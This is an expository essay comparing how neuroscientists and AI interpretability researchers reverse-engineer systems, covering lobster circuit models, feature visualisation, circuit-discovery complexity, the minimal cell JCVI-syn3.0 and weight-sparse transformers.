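Ion channels matter because a circuit's behaviour depends on its neurons as well as its connections. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) showed this with a model of a small circuit that controls muscles in a crustacean's stomach. The circuit's neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

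The model has three neurons and seven synapses. The researchers chose five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, with different mixtures of ion channels. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each and the other three six. The number of combinations is

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and they simulated every one. About 4 million produced bursts in the right order. To set a stricter standard, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the model circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the range found in the lobsters.

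These circuits differed widely. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a realistic rhythm, and all but one of the synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. Two of the circuits produced very similar rhythms even though every synapse and ion channel value that the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three. So a biologist who recorded only the rhythm could not work out the strengths of the synapses.

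The reverse inference fails too. Some of the model circuits had identical synapses but behaved differently because their neurons differed. In one, a single neuron fired steadily while the other two were silent, and in another, all three neurons produced the normal sequence of bursts. Even a connectome that included the exact strength of every synapse would not have distinguished them. Connectomes leave out the neurons' own properties, and *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, which uses an extended version of the model, suggests that this is a serious gap because the rhythm tolerates changes to those properties less well than changes to the synapses.

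A simulation can show that many circuits would work without showing that animals have them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether searching a large database of models is a suitable way to find out. Prinz and colleagues point out that a real circuit also has to work when chemicals alter its neurons, which might rule out some of their solutions. But they cite measurements showing that the same ion channel can be several times more abundant in one animal than in another, even in the same identified neuron. Newer models also give the same basic result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes model circuits whose bursts all start and end in the same order, even though seven of the 15 parameters range over more than 94% of their permitted values.

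Artificial networks trained on the same task can also end up with different weights, but researchers can read those weights directly rather than infer them from the network's behaviour. They also know how each unit combines its inputs, and no signals travel outside the listed connections. The weights and architecture together therefore determine what the network will do with any input, which no connectome has yet done for an animal.

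This part of Olah's second advantage has held completely for language models. He also hoped researchers could read algorithms directly off the weights, but this has been harder. They first have to know what the units represent, and in language models attention also changes the effective connection between two features from text to text.

### Units that share weights

Networks that process images usually apply the same detector at every position in the picture. If a detector covers a grid of 112 by 112 positions, for instance, the network contains 12,544 copies of one unit, all with the same weights, so researchers only need to understand one copy. Olah estimated that this left only about 1,000 different units in the early layers of InceptionV1, even on a generous definition of "early". That is few enough for researchers to study each one. The first visual area of the human brain, by comparison,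 has about 150 million neurons.

Brains have repetition too, but it is less exact. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that biologists have sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,400 types, an average of about 17 neurons per type. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that connection strengths varied surprisingly widely, both between two flies and within the same fly. Only the strong connections were reliably the same. Biologists who understand one neuron of a type therefore can't assume they know the details of another.

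Language models share weights differently. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so researchers don't have to study each unit again for every word. This advantage has weakened more than the other five, because the models are now too large to study exhaustively even with shared weights. GPT-3 has about 350 times as many weights as the MICrONS map has synapses. Researchers now use another language model to label most features, or trace the model's computation on one short text at a time, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

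### Designing the perfect input

A unit that responds to photographs of dogs' heads might be detecting the whole head, only an ear, or some texture that usually appears near dogs. Olah added that researchers often can't list all the possibilities in advance, so they can't simply design an experiment to choose between them.

Feature visualisation avoids this by starting with random noise and gradually changing the image to activate the unit more strongly. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes:

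new *x* = old *x* + η × ∂*a*/∂*x*

Here *x* is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, *a* is the unit's activation, and η sets the size of the step. For example, a unit with weights 0.8 and −0.1 that receives the inputs 0.5 and 2 has an activation of 0.2. The slopes equal the weights, so with η at 0.1, the inputs become 0.58 and 1.99, and the activation rises to 0.265. After many steps on an image, the result might be a complete dog's head or just an eye. Olah argued that anything in the final image must be there because it made the unit respond more.

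That is slightly too strong, as he partly acknowledged. Researchers usually have to add constraints, known as regularisation, to get recognisable images, and some of what appears may come from those constraints. An image may also be so unlike any photograph that the unit responds to it in an unusual way. The same procedure produces adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a network give the wrong answer. An image of what activates a unit most also won't necessarily show what else activates it. For the unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, a single picture of a cat would be misleading.

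Biologists can't calculate these slopes for a living neuron, but they can train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses, then optimise images to increase the predicted response. The network in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* learned from the MICrONS mouse's responses to natural videos. Olah worried that an image made this way might contain things that activate the artificial network but don't affect the real neuron. Experimenters can partly address this by showing the image to the animal. A strong response would show that the image as a whole activates the neuron, but they would still have to remove parts of it to find out which ones are necessary.

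Feature visualisation is harder to apply to language models because text can't be changed gradually the way an image can. For example, there is no word a tenth of the way from "dog" to "cat". Researchers mostly look instead at the existing texts that activate a feature most. Those texts don't separate what causes the feature to activate from what only correlates with it, so researchers need interventions to check their interpretation.

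### Changing the parts

Biologists can use optogenetics to switch neurons on or off with light, but they must first give the animal genes that make its neurons sensitive to light. For experiments like those of Randi and colleagues, every neuron must also contain a second protein that shows its activity. *TWISP* (Sharma, Randi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the light used to read the activity must not also stimulate the neurons, and that the animal must survive making large amounts of both proteins. To avoid harming the worms as they developed, the researchers used a drug to switch on the genes later. The worms survived but were still much less active than normal ones.

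Shiu and colleagues could activate only neuron types that they could identify in the connectome and for which suitable flies existed. They tested ten flies for each type.

Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value without first affecting anything else, and can undo the change perfectly. Olah mentions work in which researchers disabled particular units in an image-generating network to remove trees or windows from its pictures. In another case, researchers made a game-playing network blind to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Researchers can also edit individual weights, far more precisely than biologists can alter the synapses of a living brain.

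Interventions have remained just as easy in language models. Researchers can replace a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, an experiment that neuroscientists cannot match in a brain. The results are harder to interpret, especially when later parts of the network compensate for a missing one. Olah also saw it as a bonus that his experiments harmed no animals, though he thought people should consider whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral concern.

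### Studying the same system

Thousands of researchers can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all knew, for example, that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars. Each discovery gave the next researcher a starting point. Neuroscientists who find an interesting neuron usually lose access to it before long, and their colleagues never get access to it.

He overstated the contrast for small animals. Every normal *C. elegans* has a neuron called AVAR, so Randi and colleagues could combine measurements from 113 worms. But they also found that one neuron's response to another often varied between worms, and even between trials on the same worm. The MICrONS project took both its recordings and its wiring map from one mouse, which avoids differences between animals. The team had to cut up the tissue to map it, though, so nobody could test ideas from the map on that mouse.

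For language models, the advantage depends on who has the weights. Anyone can download InceptionV1, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private. Outsiders can send text to Claude and read the reply, but they can't record its activations or disable its features. They can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, so they have to try the method on an openly available model. If they get a different result, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the models work differently.

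An outside researcher therefore has less access to the inside of Claude than to the brain of a fruit fly, since anyone can download the fly's connectome. The companies' own researchers still have all the access Olah described. But much of the value of a shared system is that people can check one another's work, and only a few people can do that for the leading commercial models.

### Are language models the easier case?

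In 2026 Olah presented the comparison to neuroscientists in a video keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. The organisers did not post the talk online, at his request, so the argument is known mainly from *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's reconstruction from notes. By that account, he wanted neuroscientists to help study language models, and told them that the models are easier to study than brains and that if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either.

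The attendee agreed about access, but objected that many people at such a conference want to understand animals rather than intelligent systems in general. The audience did not seem to like the talk, and they applauded an openly hostile question.

Better access is not enough to support Olah's argument, because a system can be easier to experiment on and still harder to understand. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* argues that brains may be easier to interpret than current networks. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward, although they had only crude electrodes and could not pause or copy the brain. The essay suggests that nobody would have expected such success from interpretability researchers under the same conditions. It offers a possible reason: each neuron in a brain connects to relatively few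 others, which may keep concepts more separate.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because finding a place where stimulation changes behaviour doesn't explain how the surrounding circuit works, and researchers have since produced equally striking effects in language models. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which it had turned up the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought almost every conversation back to the bridge. The essay concedes that selective reporting may exaggerate the successes of brain research, and that far more people have worked on brains.

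Barrett, Morcos and Macke say in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that biological networks are substantially more complex than artificial ones, which supports Olah's view. That seems right for a mouse or a human, but less clearly so for a worm with 300 neurons compared with a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Failure to explain language models would be a bad sign for explaining the human brain in full, at least with the same methods. But biologists might still be able to explain how a worm reverses or how a fly extends its proboscis.

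## What does full access to the weights leave unexplained?

Jonas and Kording's test on the 6502 microprocessor is the strongest reason to doubt that full access is enough. They had as much access to the chip as researchers have to a neural network, yet their analyses did not reveal how the chip computes.

This argument shows that access has to be combined with other knowledge. Access is still useful, since engineers who know computer architecture do understand the 6502. But researchers who have every weight may still be unable to choose between rival explanations or search through all the possibilities. They may not know what a part is for, and a correct explanation may be too long for anyone to follow.

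### Two explanations of four units

In biology, underdetermination often comes from missing data, as when biologists have recorded the rhythm in a lobster's stomach but not the circuit behind it. A very small network shows why the problem persists in artificial networks even though no data are missing.

The network receives two binary digits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and should answer 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. It has four units:

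*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₄ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

It calculates the total *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ − 2*h*₄ and answers 1 if this is more than 0.5.

| Digits | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

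A researcher might look for a set of units that gives the right answers when all the other units are set to zero. The first two units pass this test because each detects one of the two ways the digits can differ. The last two also pass, because *h*₃ counts the ones and *h*₄ cancels the count when there are two. These two circuits use different methods and share no units. Six of the 16 possible sets of units give the right answer every time.

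Anyone can see from the weights that the network uses both methods, so the researcher's test was too weak. But suppose the network had only the last two units. One researcher might describe them in terms of logic, with *h*₃ indicating that at least one digit is 1, *h*₄ indicating that both are, and the network outputting 1 when the first is true and the second false. Another might say that the network adds the digits in binary, with *h*₄ as the carry, and outputs the right-hand digit of the sum. Both descriptions fit every input and predict the same answers if someone swaps activations between inputs, so that experiment can't distinguish them.

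Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence can rule out every alternative. Some interpretability researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, but several circuits may fit the evidence, and each may have more than one interpretation. Others start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out, and they may find that it fits in several places.

### Three accounts of how a network combines shuffles

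Researchers have disagreed in this way about real trained networks. The networks had one layer of hidden units and learned to combine members of a mathematical group, a set of operations with a rule for combining any two into a third. Modular addition is one example, and the 120 ways to rearrange five cards are another. For the cards, the network receives two shuffles, *x* and *y*, and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as *y* followed by *x*. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can check them all.

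Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and scores each possible answer by how completely the reverse of that answer would cancel the product. Stander and colleagues later studied the same kind of network and proposed that it works by elimination. On their account, a unit tests one property of the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in place 1 to place 3. If the combined shuffle doesn't do this, the unit favours the answers that don't either.

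Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a pattern in the weights that both teams had overlooked. The simplest version for five cards needs 25 units, one for each combination of a starting place and a finishing place. The network also assigns a number to each place. The unit for "from place 1 to place 3" compares two places:

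- where *y* actually leaves the card that started in place 1
- where that card would need to be for *x* to move it to place 3

The unit subtracts the number of the actual place from the number of the needed place and replaces a negative result with zero. If the result is positive, the unit lowers the score of every answer that moves place 1 to place 3. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the score of an answer is therefore

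score = − sum over all cards of max(0, number of needed place − number of actual place)

For the right answer, every card is where it needs to be, so the score is zero. For a wrong answer, some cards are in the wrong place. The needed places and the actual places each include every place once, so the differences between them add up to zero. Since some differences aren't zero, at least one must be positive, which makes the score negative.

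For example, suppose there are three cards, and places 1, 2 and 3 are assigned the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Shuffle *y* swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and *x* then swaps those in places 2 and 3. For the wrong answer "no card moves" to be right, the first card would need to be in place 1 after *y*, but it is in place 2, a difference of −1. The second would need to be in place 3 but is in place 1, a difference of 2. The third would need to be in place 2 but is in place 3, a difference of −1. Only the 2 counts, so this answer scores −2.

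Chughtai and colleagues correctly noticed that each unit uses a single kind of matrix, but did not explain how the units multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues correctly noticed that a unit responds the same way to whole families of shuffles, but their account left many possible choices for the weights. Wu and colleagues proved that any unit whose input weights have both properties must also follow the pattern in the new account. The new account also explained why these networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. The common kind needs 25 units, and the rarer one needs at least 100.

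Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network, and the results agreed with it. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the account could not fit, the results also favored the account. Different results could have counted against the account, but the results Stander and colleagues got support it only weakly.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a proof of how accurate the network is. A program constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how much higher it scores the right answer than the best wrong one. It then calculates the most that lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 5 and can shrink by at most 3, the real network must also get the right answer. If it could shrink by 6, the program can't guarantee anything for that input. Trying every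 input would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation only helps if it gives a good guarantee with less computation.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffles. Trying every input took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, while the program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on the elimination account guaranteed nothing for any of them. This doesn't refute that account, because Wu and colleagues may have been unnecessarily pessimistic when they translated it into a proof.

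In many of the networks where the new explanation failed, the researchers could see how the weights departed from it. Some networks, for example, lacked units for certain combinations of places. So even with every weight of a tiny network, the researchers could explain only about half of the cases, though they could tell from the failed proofs where to look for the gaps. The teams had disagreed mostly because their descriptions were incomplete, which more work could fix, but further study of the weights would not settle whether the two units in the earlier example perform logic or arithmetic.

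### Why the search can take too long

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked how hard it is to find a circuit when researchers have the whole network. One of their basic questions was whether a given network contains a circuit of at most *u* units that produces the same output as the full network on one given input.

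Testing every set of units soon takes too long as networks grow. A network of 60 units has about 10¹⁸ sets, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 37 years to test them all. Adding ten units makes the search about a thousand times longer.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the question is NP-hard. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, as most computer scientists believe, then the question is intractable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every network in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

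Adolfi and colleagues' proof uses the puzzle of whether a large crowd contains *k* people who all know one another, which is also NP-hard. They turn any such crowd into a network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. If *k* is 4, the network has a sufficient circuit of 12 units (four people, six pairs and the two extra units) only if the crowd contains four people who all know one another. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

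The difficulty remains even when researchers have the complete network, as the question assumes they do. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reached a similar conclusion about abstract models of biological networks. Perfect maps and recordings of brains would not remove the difficulty either.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions, such as which units belong to every circuit for a behaviour. Many of these are intractable too, even for networks with few layers. They also considered whether researchers could accept approximate answers, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest possible one, by either a fixed number of units or a proportion. Researchers could instead accept an algorithm that is usually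 right, or one that is always right but only usually fast. For many of the questions, they proved that none of these concessions makes the problem tractable.

Less ambitious aims are more promising. Researchers could, for instance, remove units one at a time until the network's output on a chosen input changes, then put back the last unit they removed. The remaining circuit still works and contains at least one unit it needs, although it may also contain many it doesn't need. For 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 tests. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal and show that researchers can find them efficiently. They also show how to convert some of the hard problems into forms for which computer scientists have better-understood rules of thumb.

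A worst-case result only means that some networks are hard to analyze, and a network built from a crowd puzzle is not much like one trained on text. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because researchers know little about what might make real networks easier. They also cite the unreliability of current circuit-finding methods as evidence that real networks are hard, but the methods could be unreliable for other reasons. The theorems are a good reason not to expect a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network, but a much weaker reason to think that any particular network can't be explained, since an explanation may not require the smallest circuit. Finding the smallest circuit also wouldn't explain what that circuit does.

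### What the weights do not show about a part's function

The weights determine what a network would do with any input, but not which inputs it will receive. In the network that compares two digits, *h*₄ is active only when both digits are 1. If the network never receives two 1s in use, *h*₄ contributes nothing. If it often does, removing *h*₄ from a version that has only *h*₃ and *h*₄ would cause many mistakes. The unit's causal role therefore depends partly on facts outside the network.

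The weights also don't show what the inputs and outputs stand for. The same network could control a staircase light that is on whenever the switches at each end are in different positions, or it could supply the last digit of a binary sum in a calculator. Anyone choosing between the logical and the arithmetical description would want to know which use the network has. Developers usually know what the inputs represent, and they may have the training data, but this information is separate from the weights.

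Researchers who study a circuit on only some inputs can be misled about what it does in general, because it may reproduce the network's behaviour on those inputs and fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues explain this partly by the difference between finding a circuit that works for known inputs and finding one that works for every input, which can be much harder.

### A cell whose every gene is known

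Biologists faced a similar problem with a cell whose genome they had assembled themselves. In 2016 they reported JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a smaller genome than any other known to grow on its own in a rich medium. They started from a synthetic genome with 901 genes (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*). They disrupted genes by inserting DNA to find the ones the cell would die or grow much more slowly without. They kept 473 genes, of which 438 code for proteins.

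The biologists knew the complete sequence and had good evidence that almost every gene was needed, but they could not give a specific function for 149 of the genes (about 31%). According to *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome*, 84 of these had a general description, such as "membrane protein", and the other 65 had none. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* instead reports 79 that could not be placed in a broad category.

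Ten years later, Mushegian and colleagues still put the proportion of genes with no known function at about 15%. They found similarities to known proteins for 16 of the 56 proteins that had no useful description, but experimenters still need to confirm the functions this suggests. Counts vary with the strain and the standard for calling a function known. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports 30 essential genes of unknown function in JCVI-syn3A, a closely related strain with a few more genes. *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* points out that an unfamiliar sequence may have a familiar function, because different species can use unrelated proteins for the same task.

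Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, recommended looking for the missing functions as an engineer would, by asking what the cell must be able to do and which unexplained gene might do it. For example, the minimal cell has genes for processing certain sugars, but biologists had not identified the protein that brings those sugars in. Mushegian and colleagues found that one unexplained protein resembles known sugar transporters and suggested that it might be the missing transporter.

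Other genes remain puzzling even though biologists know what happens without them. One resembles the gene for an antitoxin, a protein that protects a cell from a toxin the cell itself makes. The minimal cell grows worse without this gene, even though it lacks the toxin gene and so shouldn't need the antitoxin. Mushegian and colleagues think the protein may have a second function. They don't know why the cell also needs a gene for what looks like a disabled toxin, in which all four of the building blocks needed for the usual activity have changed.

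Whether a gene is essential also depends on the cell's surroundings. The smallest workable set of genes might change with the growth medium, just as *h*₄ might matter for some inputs but not others.

The parallel with networks is incomplete. A genome is a list of parts and instructions, and biologists can't record everything the resulting molecules do, so some of their ignorance comes from missing data. They also have the advantage of large databases of proteins in other organisms, many with functions already known, which provided the clues to the 16 proteins. Researchers who find an unfamiliar feature in a language model mostly lack a comparable catalogue.

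### Explanations that are too long to follow

Even a complete and correct explanation of a large network might be too long to be useful. Someone reading one weight per second would need about 5,500 years to read all 175 billion weights in GPT-3. Any explanation that a person can follow has to leave out nearly all of that detail.

Some philosophers and scientists therefore connect understanding with compression. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, in which people understand something better if they can produce more information about it while memorising less. Someone who knows how to combine shuffles can work out all 14,400 answers without memorising any of them. Wu and colleagues' test is based on a similar idea, since a good explanation should let people check the network with less computation.

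*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) links understanding a network to how compressible it is. In this sense, people can't understand a trained network if they can't reduce it to a description short enough to work with, even if they have every weight.

How far this limits understanding probably depends on what the network has learned. Shuffles follow a rule, so a short account can cover all of them. No rule implies that the capital of Texas is Austin, and a network that can name thousands of capitals has to store that information. Researchers might briefly explain how a language model looks up a capital, but a complete account would still need the list of capitals. Similarly, Barkai and Leibler's equation explains how a bacterium adapts, but it can't replace a list of the chemicals that the bacterium can detect.

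To understand a network, people need a description that is both short and written in concepts they can reason with. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports the view of Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading designers of current AI models, that a network must compress text very well to predict it, and that doing so requires extracting the rules behind the text. If he is right, the weights are already a compressed description of the text, but people can't read them. Compressing a computer file likewise makes it shorter but harder to read.

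Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that someone might be able to see in a computer system: the algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and how the code runs on particular hardware and data. Full access to a network makes each run almost completely transparent, because researchers can record every activation. They can also read the code and the weights, but they can't tell how these carry out an algorithm until they know what the algorithm is. Jonas and Kording were in the same position with the 6502.

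Creel recommends seeking the form of transparency most useful for the task. A record of the run may be enough to find out why a network made a particular mistake, but predicting how it will behave with unfamiliar inputs is more likely to require knowing the algorithm.

### How much does cheap testing help?

Optimists reply that access makes every hypothesis easy to test. Adolfi and colleagues quote Lindsay and Bau, who say that experiments on artificial networks can be quicker and more thorough than experiments on brains, because researchers can observe and disturb everything. Wu and colleagues, for example, could check each of their 100 networks in about a second.

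Complexity theory partly supports the optimists. Finding a small circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it. A researcher with a good guess can therefore avoid the search, and full access makes it easy to discard bad guesses and try again.

However, checking a claim about every possible input takes much more computation. Wu and colleagues could try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, but they note that this is impossible for any realistic network. A test that is easy to run can also be weak, as the interventions on the shuffle networks were. Researchers also still have to think of the hypothesis, as the microprocessor test showed.

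In most respects, studying networks differs from studying organisms only in degree. Both biologists and interpretability researchers face rival explanations, enormous numbers of possibilities, parts with no obvious purpose and systems too large to describe in full. Access to the weights removes most of the problems caused by missing or noisy data and lets researchers work on the remaining ones with much less effort.

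Researchers can turn a good explanation of a network into a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour, because nothing that determines its output is hidden. This is a difference in kind from biology, where researchers can't do the same for a worm because its wiring diagram leaves out some of its signals. But Wu and colleagues have proved such results only for networks small enough that they could also have checked every input.

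## Can organisms and networks be understood without reverse engineering them?

Reverse engineering assumes that a system can be divided into parts that investigators can study separately. If every part depends heavily on all the others, even full access to the system won't help much. This is one reason some researchers doubt that reverse engineering is necessary for understanding organisms and networks. They would rather explain these systems by how they formed, or describe them without mentioning individual parts. Others would settle for predicting and controlling them.

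### Systems that nearly come apart

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If some cubicles start out warm and others cold, the temperature evens out within each room in a few hours, but differences between rooms last much longer. One can therefore predict a room's temperatures over the next hour without studying the other rooms, and predict the next few days using only the average temperature of each room.

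Simon also gave a reason to expect evolved systems to be like this. Imagine two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Customers often interrupt them, and whatever they are assembling at that moment falls apart. One builds each watch in a single go. The other first makes stable units of ten parts, then combines ten of these into a larger unit, and so on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the chances of finishing without one are

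0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 for a unit of ten parts

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 for a whole watch

In Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, the first has to start over whenever he is interrupted, and he finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. The second builds his watches from stable subassemblies, so he never loses more than a few minutes' work. Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when they can form from stable smaller ones.

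That is a reason to expect organisms to have parts, but it doesn't prove that the parts stay independent once they work together. The argument applies less well to networks, because training adjusts all the weights at once and doesn't have to assemble the network from finished units. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. In a non-linear system, even a weak interaction between two parts can have a large effect. Thompson's evolved circuit is an extreme case, since some of its cells affected its behavior without being connected to the output.

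### Training a network to come apart

Researchers can also try to train a network so that it can be separated into parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

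The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with everything outside it held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

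The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high enough average indicates a list inside a list. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the cut-off is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. The same two brackets in 20 pieces give an average of only 0.1, so the model should wrongly write one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete model made it on long lists. Dense models of similar ability did too, which suggests that they count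 brackets in a similar way.

This is good evidence that training can make a network much easier to reverse engineer. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

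Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went beyond chosen tasks and asked what single weights do across all of a model's text. They removed one weight at a time, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places in a short computer program. They then restored the weight only in the places that fitted the description:

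recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in the described places lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. To pass, a description needed a recovery of at least 0.75, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 0.25. The description also had to cover no more than half of the text, and the result had to hold on new text.

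| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

The sparse networks did far better, but most of their nonzero weights still failed the test. A description that passes specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. So even networks trained to be nearly decomposable are only partly decomposable, at least if single weights are the pieces.

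Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse networks to study ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translate between their activations. When they changed how the sparse model represented the kind of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind. A second experiment, on punctuation at the end of a line of code, worked less well. The researchers concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, in which case the reverse engineer's assumption would fail for the models that are most important to understand.

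### Explaining a system by how it formed

In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra says she thinks interpretability researchers who study only the finished network risk accepting a wrong explanation because it fits the behaviour they see. Without knowing how a system developed, she writes, it is "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis." Her example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans once thought the nesting bird took this as an honour and was showing Christian hospitality. That story fits how eagerly the bird feeds the cuckoo chick, even after losing her own, but it doesn't explain how such behaviour could have evolved, which suggests that the cuckoo is tricking her.

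The small network that learned modular addition is evidence for her view, since only its training history could explain why it suddenly improved on new sums. But Nanda and colleagues could follow the circular method through training only because they had already worked it out in the finished network. Before that, they would not have known which five frequencies to track. The researchers who studied Thompson's circuit did get a clue from one of its ancestors, though they still had to find the mechanism by experiment.

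Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose explaining a system by what it had to be able to do. Their main example is the series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Researchers trained many-layered networks to classify photographs, without using brain recordings. Yet successive layers of these networks predicted the responses of neurons in successive areas of monkeys' brains at least as well as models fitted directly to such recordings. Untrained networks and layers matched with the wrong area did worse. The networks that worked best came from computer vision researchers who wanted to win image classification contests and mostly knew nothing about neuroscience.

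Cao and Yamins take this to mean that object recognition has few good solutions, so evolution and engineers arrived at similar ones. On their view, the neurons respond as they do because a system with that general structure could hardly recognise objects any other way. This explains why the brain has certain features, whereas a mechanism explains how they work.

Their general argument is that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. They call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B:

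{systems that can do A} ⊆ {systems that can do B}

Cao and Yamins admit that this is a tautology, but they use it to argue that scientists should study difficult, realistic tasks, because a simplified task has many solutions that may have little in common with the brain's. Interpretability researchers have mostly studied simplified tasks, and their most complete explanations are of networks that do arithmetic or combine shuffles. Different transformers may do modular addition in different ways, which is consistent with Cao and Yamins's argument.

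However, narrowing the set of solutions doesn't necessarily leave similar ones. The model circuits that met Prinz and colleagues' strictest standard for a realistic lobster rhythm still varied enormously. The match between brains and image networks is therefore evidence about vision in particular. Guest and colleagues would add that two things can match closely without being the same, as bone china and porcelain do.

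Cao and Yamins accept much of this. If a feature is an accident of history, they say, their approach can't explain it because there is no "why" to find. They avoid the strongest claims in the dispute over adaptation by treating the approach as a heuristic for generating hypotheses about likely features. After finding a network that resembles a brain area, scientists should still look for the parts of the brain area that correspond to parts of the network. The approach therefore gives reverse engineers something to look for, which Jonas and Kording's analyses of the 6502 lacked.

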